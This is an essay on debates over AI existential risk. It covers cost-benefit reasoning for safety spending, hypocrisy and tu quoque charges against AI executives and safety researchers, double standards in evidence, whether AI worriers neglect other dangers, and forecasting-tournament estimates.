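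None of these comparisons can show by itself that AI safety is underfunded, because that depends on what the money would achieve. Suppose the American government considers a $1 billion research programme. If a life is valued at $10 million, the programme must save 100 American lives in expectation, which means lowering the probability of extinction by about 3 in 10 million. At Chevalier's $0.75 million, it must lower the probability by about 4 in a million. Even at that lower value, someone who puts the risk at 1 percent would only need to believe that the programme could reduce it by 1/2,500 of its size. This is a good argument for spending more as long as there are promising projects to fund. It does not justify $310 billion a year, because the three-hundredth billion would probably go to much worse projects than the first.

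Spending more could even do harm. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an online post, uses Jones's work to argue that spending should be over a thousand times higher. One commenter on the post noted that many people in the field accuse one another of making the danger worse. The commenter would be very concerned if a government suddenly spent $100 billion a year.

In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans thinks the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI down dramatically. The main cost of a slowdown would be lost output, as in the pandemic. If the United States lost 1 percent of GDP for one year, the cost would be $850 per person. If each life is valued at $10 million, that slowdown would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 12,000. This calculation leaves out anyone who would die waiting for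 a treatment that faster progress would have brought.

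## What does a charge of hypocrisy prove about an argument over AI risk?

Some employees of AI companies want those companies to slow down AI development, and critics accuse them of hypocrisy. Such a charge is a tu quoque (Latin for "you too"), which answers an argument by pointing to the arguer's inconsistent conduct or beliefs.

Suppose a doctor who smokes tells a patient to give up cigarettes because they cause cancer, and the patient answers, "But you smoke." The answer doesn't show that the warning is false, because cigarettes cause cancer whether or not the doctor smokes. But it may give the patient reason to doubt that the doctor believes the warning, that the doctor has any right to blame the patient for smoking, or that people can follow the advice.

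### What the doctor's smoking is evidence of

Patients can't check most medical claims themselves, so they rely on doctors to say what they think. The philosopher Scott Aikin argues in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* (2008) that hypocrisy can therefore be indirect evidence. If a doctor's conduct suggests that they don't believe their own warning, patients have less reason to take their word for it.

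Aikin adds several conditions. The speaker's circumstances must be similar to the listener's. A father who sends his child to bed at 7:30 and stays up late is not a hypocrite, because adults need less sleep. The conduct must be a habit, so a vegetarian who once gives in and eats ribs may still be sincere. It must also be recent, because an atheist who was an altar boy thirty years ago has probably just changed his mind. Isserow and Klein likewise think that a mismatch between words and actions is not enough for hypocrisy.

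The doctor's smoking may also show that the advice is too demanding. If someone with medical training and strong reasons to quit can't do it, telling patients to rely on willpower is probably poor advice. But the doctor's failure to quit also supports the warning that cigarettes are addictive. Aikin calls this reply "tu quoque judo" because it turns the accusation against the accuser.

Sincerity matters less when the speaker offers evidence that others can check. A patient who reads the cancer studies no longer needs to trust the doctor, although Aikin notes that an insincere speaker may have picked only the studies that support the advice. A p(doom) is mostly personal judgment, so listeners have more reason to ask whether the speaker believes it. But showing that one forecaster is insincere does little to discredit an estimate that many others reached independently.

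### Who has the standing to blame

Fritz and Miller begin *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* with Jeff and Kate, who both cheat on the law school entrance test. When Jeff reproaches Kate, she asks, "Who are you to blame me?" Kate deserves blame for cheating, but Jeff seems to have lost the right to blame her. If he blamed himself as well, her question would lose its force.

On Fritz and Miller's account, hypocrites have done what they condemn and are disposed to blame others for it but not themselves, without a good reason for the difference. Fritz and Miller argue that people have the right to blame one another because they are moral equals, and that hypocrites forfeit this right by implicitly rejecting that equality. The philosopher Macalester Bell objects that petty and arrogant people also show moral faults when they blame others, yet nobody thinks they lose the right to blame. Fritz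 and Miller answer that only the hypocrite rejects the equality on which the right depends.

A person needs standing to blame others, but not to warn them. An arsonist who shouts that the house is on fire can be telling the truth. Similarly, an AI executive who calls rivals reckless and excuses the same conduct at their own company may lack the standing to blame them, but the rivals may still be reckless. Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies he accused, but on Fritz and Miller's account he keeps his standing as long as he is equally ready to blame himself.

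### The charge against Paul Christiano

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. In November, he told an audience in Toronto that most of them would most likely die "because of an AI accident" (Gibbs, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, 2026). In *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, Wilkins (2026) replied that Christiano's actions undermined his position. Wilkins asked why AI researchers wouldn't spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls" if they truly believed that their company's products could wipe out humanity.

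Wilkins overstates the forecast by suggesting that the odds of avoiding a takeover may be no better than even. Christiano gave those odds only for a world in which developers build AI as fast as they can. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), his overall estimate was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year".

Wilkins also overstates Christiano's role in building AI. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano sits on its safety committee and is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

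A high estimate of the risk doesn't tell a person whether to join or stay away. In September Christiano put the risk at 15 percent over three years. Suppose that a catastrophe would kill everyone, and that his work on the committee lowers the risk by a thousandth of its size. The expected saving is

8 billion × 0.15 × 0.001 = 1.2 million lives.

If Christiano's presence on the board instead reassured regulators who would otherwise have acted, and raised the risk by the same fraction, it would cause 1.2 million deaths. A higher p(doom) makes both numbers larger. Wilkins's question is therefore a good objection only if Christiano does more harm than good on the board, or would do more good elsewhere, and we can't tell whether either is true from the size of the risk. Pulling out wires would probably achieve little, since OpenAI would repair the damage and its rivals would carry on.

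Some people who share Christiano's fears make a better objection. One commenter on the LessWrong version of the statement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, thought ties to OpenAI had made safety researchers act with less integrity, and that joining the board would keep Christiano from speaking honestly about AI companies. Others noted that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which restricted criticism of the company, and had never said so publicly. Christiano confirmed this when asked, and said he owns no OpenAI equity.

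His conduct since then counts somewhat against the prediction that he would keep quiet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he wants AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which could take six to twelve months. Even from a board member speaking as a private citizen, that is unwelcome criticism of a company's main work. His statement doesn't show that he has changed anything inside OpenAI. His committee has formal authority to halt a model's release, but another LessWrong commenter pointed out that much of the danger comes from training a system and using it internally, before any release.

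### Why executives keep building

In *The Big Whine* (2026), the economist Dean Baker makes a harsher charge against the heads of AI companies. He imagines a fertilizer company that announces its product is a horrible carcinogen and keeps shipping it by the truckload. Baker writes that if Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei really fear a catastrophe, they can shut their companies down. He suspects they want subsidies, excited investors and protection from lawsuits. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Serazio also sees the warnings as a way to advertise the technology's power.

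Executives usually reply that they are in a race. If one AI company closed, its rivals would continue, whereas closing the fertilizer company would stop its poison from reaching farms. Amodei has said that building too fast risks losing control, while building too slowly could let authoritarian countries get ahead, according to TIME's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*. Market Realist reported that Stuart Russell believes that the chief executives of the main AI companies want to "disarm" but that investors would fire any who did so alone. Aikin gives a similar defense of people who fly while calling for action on climate change. Train passengers could overpower a robber if they all rushed him, but he would shoot anyone who tried it alone, so a passenger who says "we should all rush him" and stays seated is not a hypocrite.

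The race reply, that executives keep building because they distrust their rivals, makes their conduct weaker evidence of what they believe. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that an executive believes the warning, and that everyone who disbelieved it would keep building. If only 5 percent of believers would also keep building, then learning that this executive does so lowers the chance of belief to 0.05/1.05, or about 5 percent. If 60 percent of believers would keep building because they distrust their rivals, the chance falls only to 0.6/1.6, or about 38 percent. Employees with the same fear make opposite choices. Coxon resigned from Anthropic, while Hubinger stayed and said that the company was "trying its best", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

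Statements made without a financial motive are better evidence of sincerity. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in the technology industry. Alexander also cites researchers who were willing to give up money to speak, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. According to The Washington Times (2026), Coxon says that senior people at AI companies express the same fear in private and tone it down for the press. Coxon is only one witness, and people who quit can't prove the sincerity of those who stayed. Still, the combined evidence makes it unlikely that the companies invented the fear as advertising.

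But sincere people can also act from self-interest. An executive may believe in the danger and still too readily conclude that the world is safer with their own company in the lead. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that developers have several motives at once, including the thought that somebody else will do it anyway and the desire to make "tons of money" (openparliament.ca has the transcript). An executive might also think that the company should stop but lack the will to give up the work, like the smoking doctor. These explanations lead us to expect different conduct.

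| Why the person keeps going | What we should expect to see |
|---|---|
| A race that nobody can stop alone | They accept strict limits that also bind their rivals, and help to bring them about |
| Influence from inside | They can name decisions they changed and say what would make them leave |
| Weakness of will | They admit that they should stop, and welcome a limit even if it binds only them |
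| Self-interest | They support limits that hurt rivals and resist those that would cost them their lead |

A call for regulation is weak evidence by itself, because any of these motives could produce it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who want governments, rivals or other institutions to impose restraint. Stronger evidence would be a leading company backing a specific rule that hurt it more than its competitors, such as a cap on the most capable systems. Christiano thinks that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to one. If he is right, people at those two companies can't treat the race as outside their control, and they would have to show that they had tried to reach an agreement.

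The race reply also answers the charge of insincerity better than the charge of wrongdoing. If five people point guns at Thomson's Smith, and each says that the other four will shoot anyway, each may be right that lowering one gun won't save him, but that doesn't give any of them permission to fire. To answer the charge of wrongdoing, an executive must also claim that their company makes a catastrophe less likely than it would be without the company, and they should be able to support that claim with more than good intentions.

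Critics can't consistently accuse executives both of not believing their own warnings about AI and of knowingly gambling with everyone's lives. Executives who don't believe the warnings may be dishonest or careless, but they can only be gambling knowingly if they believe the danger is real. In that case, their conduct is no reason for anyone else to dismiss the danger.

### Isolated demands for rigor

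People can also be inconsistent in the standards they apply to evidence. Scott Alexander named one form of this in Slate Star Codex's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014). The philosopher Heraclitus supposedly held that nobody can step into the same river twice, because everything changes. Alexander imagines him as a cattle thief in the Old West who tells ranchers that the cow he took is no longer the cow they bought, but who still expects to get back the money he puts in the bank. His theory might be respectable if he applied it to everybody's property, but he uses it only when he wants to take other people's cows.

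Alexander's second example is a "Science Czar" who judges studies of the minimum wage. When economists find that it helps the economy, the czar asks for stronger statistics, then for a randomized trial, then for proof that nobody has hidden unfavorable results. When a study of six restaurants in Ohio suggests that the minimum wage does slight harm, the czar declares the question settled. Each demand was reasonable, but the czar should have made the same demands of the Ohio study, which would have met none of them.

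Pointing this out is itself a tu quoque, so it has the same limits. It shows that the czar is biased, but not that the favorable studies were good. The remedy is to keep the standard and apply it to both sides. So a fair test for anyone who proposes a standard in the argument over AI is to apply it to a case where it hurts their own side.

Some critics say that nobody should act on forecasts of events that have never happened. That standard rules out both estimates of extinction and the forecast that AI will cure aging. A critic can consistently reject both, but one who dismisses Hubinger's ten percent as a guess and then cites a guess about future cures is applying a double standard.

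Another common standard is to ignore anyone with money at stake. Applied evenly, it excludes both Amodei's warnings and the reassurances of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who, according to Alexander, runs a $3 billion AI company. It would not exclude Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger. Safety advocates who distrust LeCun because of his financial interest have to be just as wary of warnings from people who own shares in Anthropic or whose salaries depend on donors who fear extinction.

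Many safety advocates want developers to prove that a powerful system is safe before launching it. They can test that standard by asking whether they would demand the same proof for a policy they like, such as a worldwide ban. Nobody can prove that a ban wouldn't push development into secret military programs. Advocates may answer that a launch deserves the stricter standard because extinction is irreversible. That difference is relevant, but they then have to apply the stricter standard to other irreversible steps, including any ban that would be very hard to lift.

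## Do people who worry about AI neglect other dangers?

Critics often accuse people who worry about AI of ignoring other risks that are as serious, such as climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and the harm that AI already does. This selective-neglect charge can mean that the worriers underestimate other risks, that they do too little about them, or that their warnings draw the public's attention away from them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the others. For example, someone might put the chance of a nuclear war this century at 30 percent, never do anything to prevent one, and have no influence on what anybody else thinks about.

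Even if people who worry about AI are inconsistent because they neglect other dangers, that doesn't show that the danger from AI is small. The criticism can still affect what people and governments should do first.

### The case against making AI a priority

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. They said that preventing extinction from AI should be a "global priority", alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in reply that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They wrote that the world was still in a pandemic, Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change, which the statement didn't mention, had very likely begun.

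Lazar and colleagues then argued that if the signatories believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centers. If the signatories thought the danger would come only after some unpredictable scientific advance, they should give more weight to the harm AI was already doing, such as adding to inequality and helping governments restrict freedom. Lazar and colleagues also asked why anyone should trust people to handle future AI if those people won't do the hard work of handling today's.

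The journal *Nature* made a similar case that summer in an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), it argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate over regulation.

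The choice Lazar and colleagues offered leaves out a third possibility, that the danger is some years away and preparing for it takes just as long. A town that expects the sea to reach it in ten years, and needs nine years to build a wall, can't mend all its roads first. Whether AI is like this depends on when the danger will arrive, and people disagree about that more than about whether it exists. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute described a project that shows this in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez and Keiran Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The project brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25 percent, and the skeptics' was 0.1 percent. But when the question covered the next thousand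 years and a wider set of disasters, including the death of half of humanity, the worried group gave 40 percent and the skeptics gave 30 percent.

Someone who expects the danger in several centuries can reasonably deal with other problems first, but someone who accepts Christiano's estimate of 15 percent within three years can't. Critics who want the second person to change priorities have to dispute the estimate.

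Many members of the public also compare AI with other dangers. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a survey in which 31 percent of respondents disagreed with the 2023 statement. Of those, 36 percent (about one in nine of everyone surveyed) said that other priorities mattered more, often naming climate change. This was the most common objection, ahead of the beliefs that AI would not cause extinction (23 percent) and that it was not a threat yet (22 percent). Among those who disagreed, 43 percent of younger respondents mentioned other priorities, compared with 28 percent of older ones.

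The statement's wording probably raised these figures by inviting people to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One respondent wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Rethink Priorities points out that a person could think that and still want strict controls on AI.

### Do the worriers underestimate other risks?

If people who fear AI neglected other dangers, their estimates for those dangers should be no higher than everyone else's, and perhaps lower. The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also produced the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent for extinction from AI. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, disease and nuclear weapons made forecasts, first alone and then in teams. They could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

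Forecasting results contradict the charge that people who worry about AI neglect other dangers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that predictions about risk were "highly correlated across topics". Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons. The announcement does not give correlation coefficients, but a comparison in Clancy (2023), *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, suggests how strong the pattern was. Forecasters estimated the chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano, would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The third of participants most worried about AI put it at 0.14 percent, and the least worried third put it at 0.01 percent.

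The people most worried about AI thought a natural catastrophe was 14 times as likely as the least worried did. Clancy takes this as a sign of bias, since AI has nothing to do with volcanoes. He suspects the experts are pessimistic in general, because gloomy people may be more likely to study catastrophes. Superforecasters, by contrast, get regular feedback that would correct excessive optimism. If Clancy is right, people who fear AI worry too much about everything, which is the opposite of the fault their critics describe.

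Karger gives a reason to doubt that the experts were simply gloomier. The table shows the median estimates for several outcomes by 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | About 0.004% |
| Death of at least a tenth of humanity, any cause | 20% | 9% |
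| Death of at least a tenth of humanity, caused by AI | 12% | 2% |

The experts gave much higher figures than the superforecasters for AI and nuclear war, but almost the same figure for natural extinction, where both groups could use the geological record. General pessimism should have raised their estimate for natural extinction too, which suggests that the experts' pessimism was mostly about what people might do. This doesn't refute Clancy, who divided the participants by their fear of AI and asked about a smaller disaster.

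Karger thinks the data cannot show whether forecasters are unduly pessimistic or believe the world is fragile. Even the number of deaths from a supervolcano would depend partly on how people respond, because the ash could ruin harvests for years and countries would have to share food. A forecaster who expects governments to cope badly with one emergency has reason to expect them to cope badly with others. The risks may also share a cause. If AI helps terrorists make viruses, a person who expects rapid progress in AI should give higher estimates for both AI and biological risk.

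Part of the correlation could also come from the way people use numbers. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed to an experiment in which members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than in percentages. People who tend to write 5 percent for an unlikely event will give high answers about every danger, whatever they believe. The effect is probably smaller among superforecasters, who work with probabilities all the time.

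A correlation also doesn't show whether anyone's estimates are high enough. If all 169 forecasters had underestimated nuclear war by a factor of ten, those most worried about AI could still have given the highest figures for it. The forecasters' records on other questions don't help much to settle this either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 questions whose answers are now known. Participants who did well on them were no more or less worried about the long term than those who did badly.

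These forecasters also don't represent everyone who fears AI. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and have long discussed pandemics, nuclear war and AI together. An engineer who began to worry about AI last month may have thought much less about pandemics and nuclear war. Still, critics most often accuse people in and around this movement of underrating other catastrophes, and that accusation looks wrong.

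### Do warnings about extinction distract the public?

The *Nature* editorial's concern was more about public debate than about what the worriers believe. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one version of this concern in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants in their three experiments read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or emphasized its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but did not reduce their worry about immediate harms.

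In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded that talking about long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. That qualifier matters because, although a reader can worry about both extinction and fraud, an editor has only one front page and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. These experiments can't show how editors and politicians divide their time.

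A subject can get a smaller share of attention without getting less attention. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 stories a month about AI, 90 about present harms and 10 about extinction. Then interest in extinction grows, and the paper prints 150 stories a month, 50 of them about extinction. The share about present harms has fallen from 90 to 67 percent, but their number has risen from 90 to 100. To show that extinction has crowded out other subjects, a critic needs evidence that the paper would have printed more than 100 stories about present harms if interest in extinction had not grown.

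Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for some steps in the distraction argument. Critics say that talk of extinction attracts investment by making AI sound powerful. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and it could also explain why more people began to fear extinction. The statement's signatories included many academics and others with no AI company to promote. One of Swoboda's colleagues, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so a critic might want independent confirmation. The point about ChatGPT is sound regardless, but it doesn't show whether talk of extinction has influenced particular laws.

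Psychologists have studied a more general form of the charge. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new fear displaces old ones. A rival hypothesis, affect generalization, predicts that worry about one danger spreads to others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes both hypotheses and notes that earlier evidence is mixed.

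COVID-19 was a much more immediate threat than AI, so the pandemic was a hard test of whether a new worry displaces existing ones. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021). They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants considered climate change a bigger threat than the virus. If a pandemic that had closed schools and shops barely reduced this concern, headlines about a future AI are unlikely to reduce it much. However, the survey had no comparison group that escaped the pandemic, and concern about the climate might have risen without COVID-19.

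Other studies did find displacement. The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites evidence that people discussed climate change less online and paid less attention to news about it during the pandemic, and that worry about the climate falls during armed conflicts. These findings can fit with the British survey, because people may talk about a danger less but still think it is serious. For AI, critics therefore have a better case when they complain about lost airtime and political effort than when they say people have stopped caring about bias or fraud.

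*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an online post, goes further by advising readers to assume that claims that one worry about AI distracts from another are generally false. This advice is too strong for decisions with a fixed budget. If a research agency has $10 million for AI safety and spends it all on loss of control, it has none left to study discrimination. But the agency's budget may be larger because people worry about both problems.

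### When specializing is reasonable

Even someone who rates every danger correctly has to choose what to work on. A heart surgeon who never treats cancer is not neglecting cancer, because the hospital also employs oncologists. Patients do better when each doctor learns one field well. The same division of labor lets one person work on AI while others work on vaccines or solar panels.

There is also a reason to choose a field that few people have entered. Suppose, as in Jones's model of spending on AI risk, that a 1 percent increase in effort reduces a danger by some fixed fraction η of 1 percent. In a field of N people, one more person raises the effort by 1/N, so the expected loss L falls by

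η × L/N.

Suppose climate change threatens three times as much harm as AI, but 100,000 people work on it and only 1,000 work on AI risk. Suppose also that a 1% increase in the number of people working on either problem would prevent the same share of its harm. One more person would then prevent about 33 times as much harm by working on AI (1/1,000 ÷ 3/100,000). This person can consistently believe that climate change is the more serious problem and still choose to work on AI.

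The advantage disappears if the field grows to about 33,000 people, or if η is 33 times smaller for AI, perhaps because nobody knows which research would help. A field may be small because sensible people have looked at it and found nothing useful to do. Anyone who cites neglectedness therefore needs a current count of the people working in the field and some reason to think the work will succeed. After the publicity that followed Coxon's resignation, AI risk is much less neglected than it was in 2022.

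Specialization explains how people spend their working hours, but it doesn't excuse undermining work on other dangers. A heart surgeon would be wrong to tell patients to skip their cancer scans. Similarly, people who work on AI don't need to study malaria, but they shouldn't oppose cheap measures against it or sneer at those who study it. People who ask governments to make AI a global priority also need a stronger defense than people who have merely chosen a career, because a government can't leave pandemics to somebody else and has to compare the dangers.

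Price, who replied to the *Nature* editorial, accepts that time and money are limited but thinks this is a reason to study AI's short-term and long-term risks together, to avoid "inefficient specialisation". For example, a law requiring developers to report serious incidents could help catch both fraud and an AI system that escapes control. Lazar and colleagues likewise want institutions that reduce present harms and prepare society for new ones. They disagree with Price mostly about which danger should come first when one measure can't address both.

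### Timothy Gowers's change of mind

Gowers gives a frank account of how a person comes to worry about one danger and not another. In the summer of 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. In September he set up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers agreed, though he was no expert, was less worried than Tsimerman, and had long worried more about climate change than about AI. He thought the stakes were high enough that more people should study AI.

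Gowers's training gives him a reason to choose AI over climate change. One more mathematician would probably add little to the work of thousands of climate scientists, whereas few people have tried to put AI safety on firm mathematical foundations. But Tsimerman concedes that an international treaty to slow AI would probably do far more good than mathematics, especially in the short term. A mathematician who wanted only to reduce the risk might do better to campaign for a treaty. Joining a panel takes limited time, so it need not mean doing less about the climate.

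Gowers writes that he had resisted thinking about AI for fear that he would have to "face up to moral responsibilities that I would rather avoid". His reason was not that he had weighed AI against climate change. He wondered whether he could look his baby grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within five years and made no big effort to prevent it. He had once avoided Peter Singer's book *Animal Liberation* for the same reason, since people had told him that nobody could read it and go on eating meat.

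Concern about the climate later persuaded Gowers to eat much less meat, and he then found that he cared more about animals as well. Here one worry led to another, as affect generalization predicts. The order of events also suggests that people find it easier to take a problem seriously once doing so no longer requires them to give up much. One man's recollection can't prove that, but it does show how someone can, perhaps without noticing, use a genuine concern about one danger as an excuse not to examine another.

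### Do people who fear other disasters neglect AI?

Critics rarely accuse people who worry about other dangers of neglecting AI, but the tournament's evidence bears on that charge too. If forecasters who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases, then those most worried about those dangers also tended to be more worried about AI.

Some members of the public seem less even-handed. About 8 percent of those who rejected the 2023 statement said both that other priorities mattered more and that AI was not a threat yet. "Not yet" is a weak reason for anyone who fears nuclear war to give AI lower priority, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A better reason is that thousands of warheads already exist, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence. That difference is relevant for the next few years, though less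 so to someone who expects a superintelligence soon.

The superforecasters' estimates are low, but they still make AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100, and about 95 times as likely as all natural causes together. Most Americans, as Chevalier noted, want asteroid defense to be a top priority for NASA. Anyone who agrees with them, accepts the superforecasters' figures and ignores AI needs to explain why the two risks should be treated differently. They could say that engineers know how to deflect an asteroid, or that deflecting one would not deprive anybody of new medicines. Those are good reasons to choose different precautions for AI, and perhaps to spend less on it than the odds alone would justify, but not to ignore it.

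Fear of nuclear war is easier to defend, because most people who fear it are not thinking mainly of extinction. The superforecasters estimate a 2 percent chance that AI will cause the deaths of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2100. Someone who thinks an equally deadly nuclear war is more likely can consistently worry more about nuclear war.

Some people may also be calm about AI because of forecasts that turned out to be wrong. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts an 8.6 percent chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did in July 2025. Across this and three other tests of AI, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent from the experts. Anyone who dismissed AI risk because they expected slow progress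 should now reconsider.

But the experts were not better forecasters in general. They expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts may have expected rapid change in every technology and happened to be closer to the truth about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The next group of questions will be settled in 2030, and few of them bear directly on whether AI could cause extinction.
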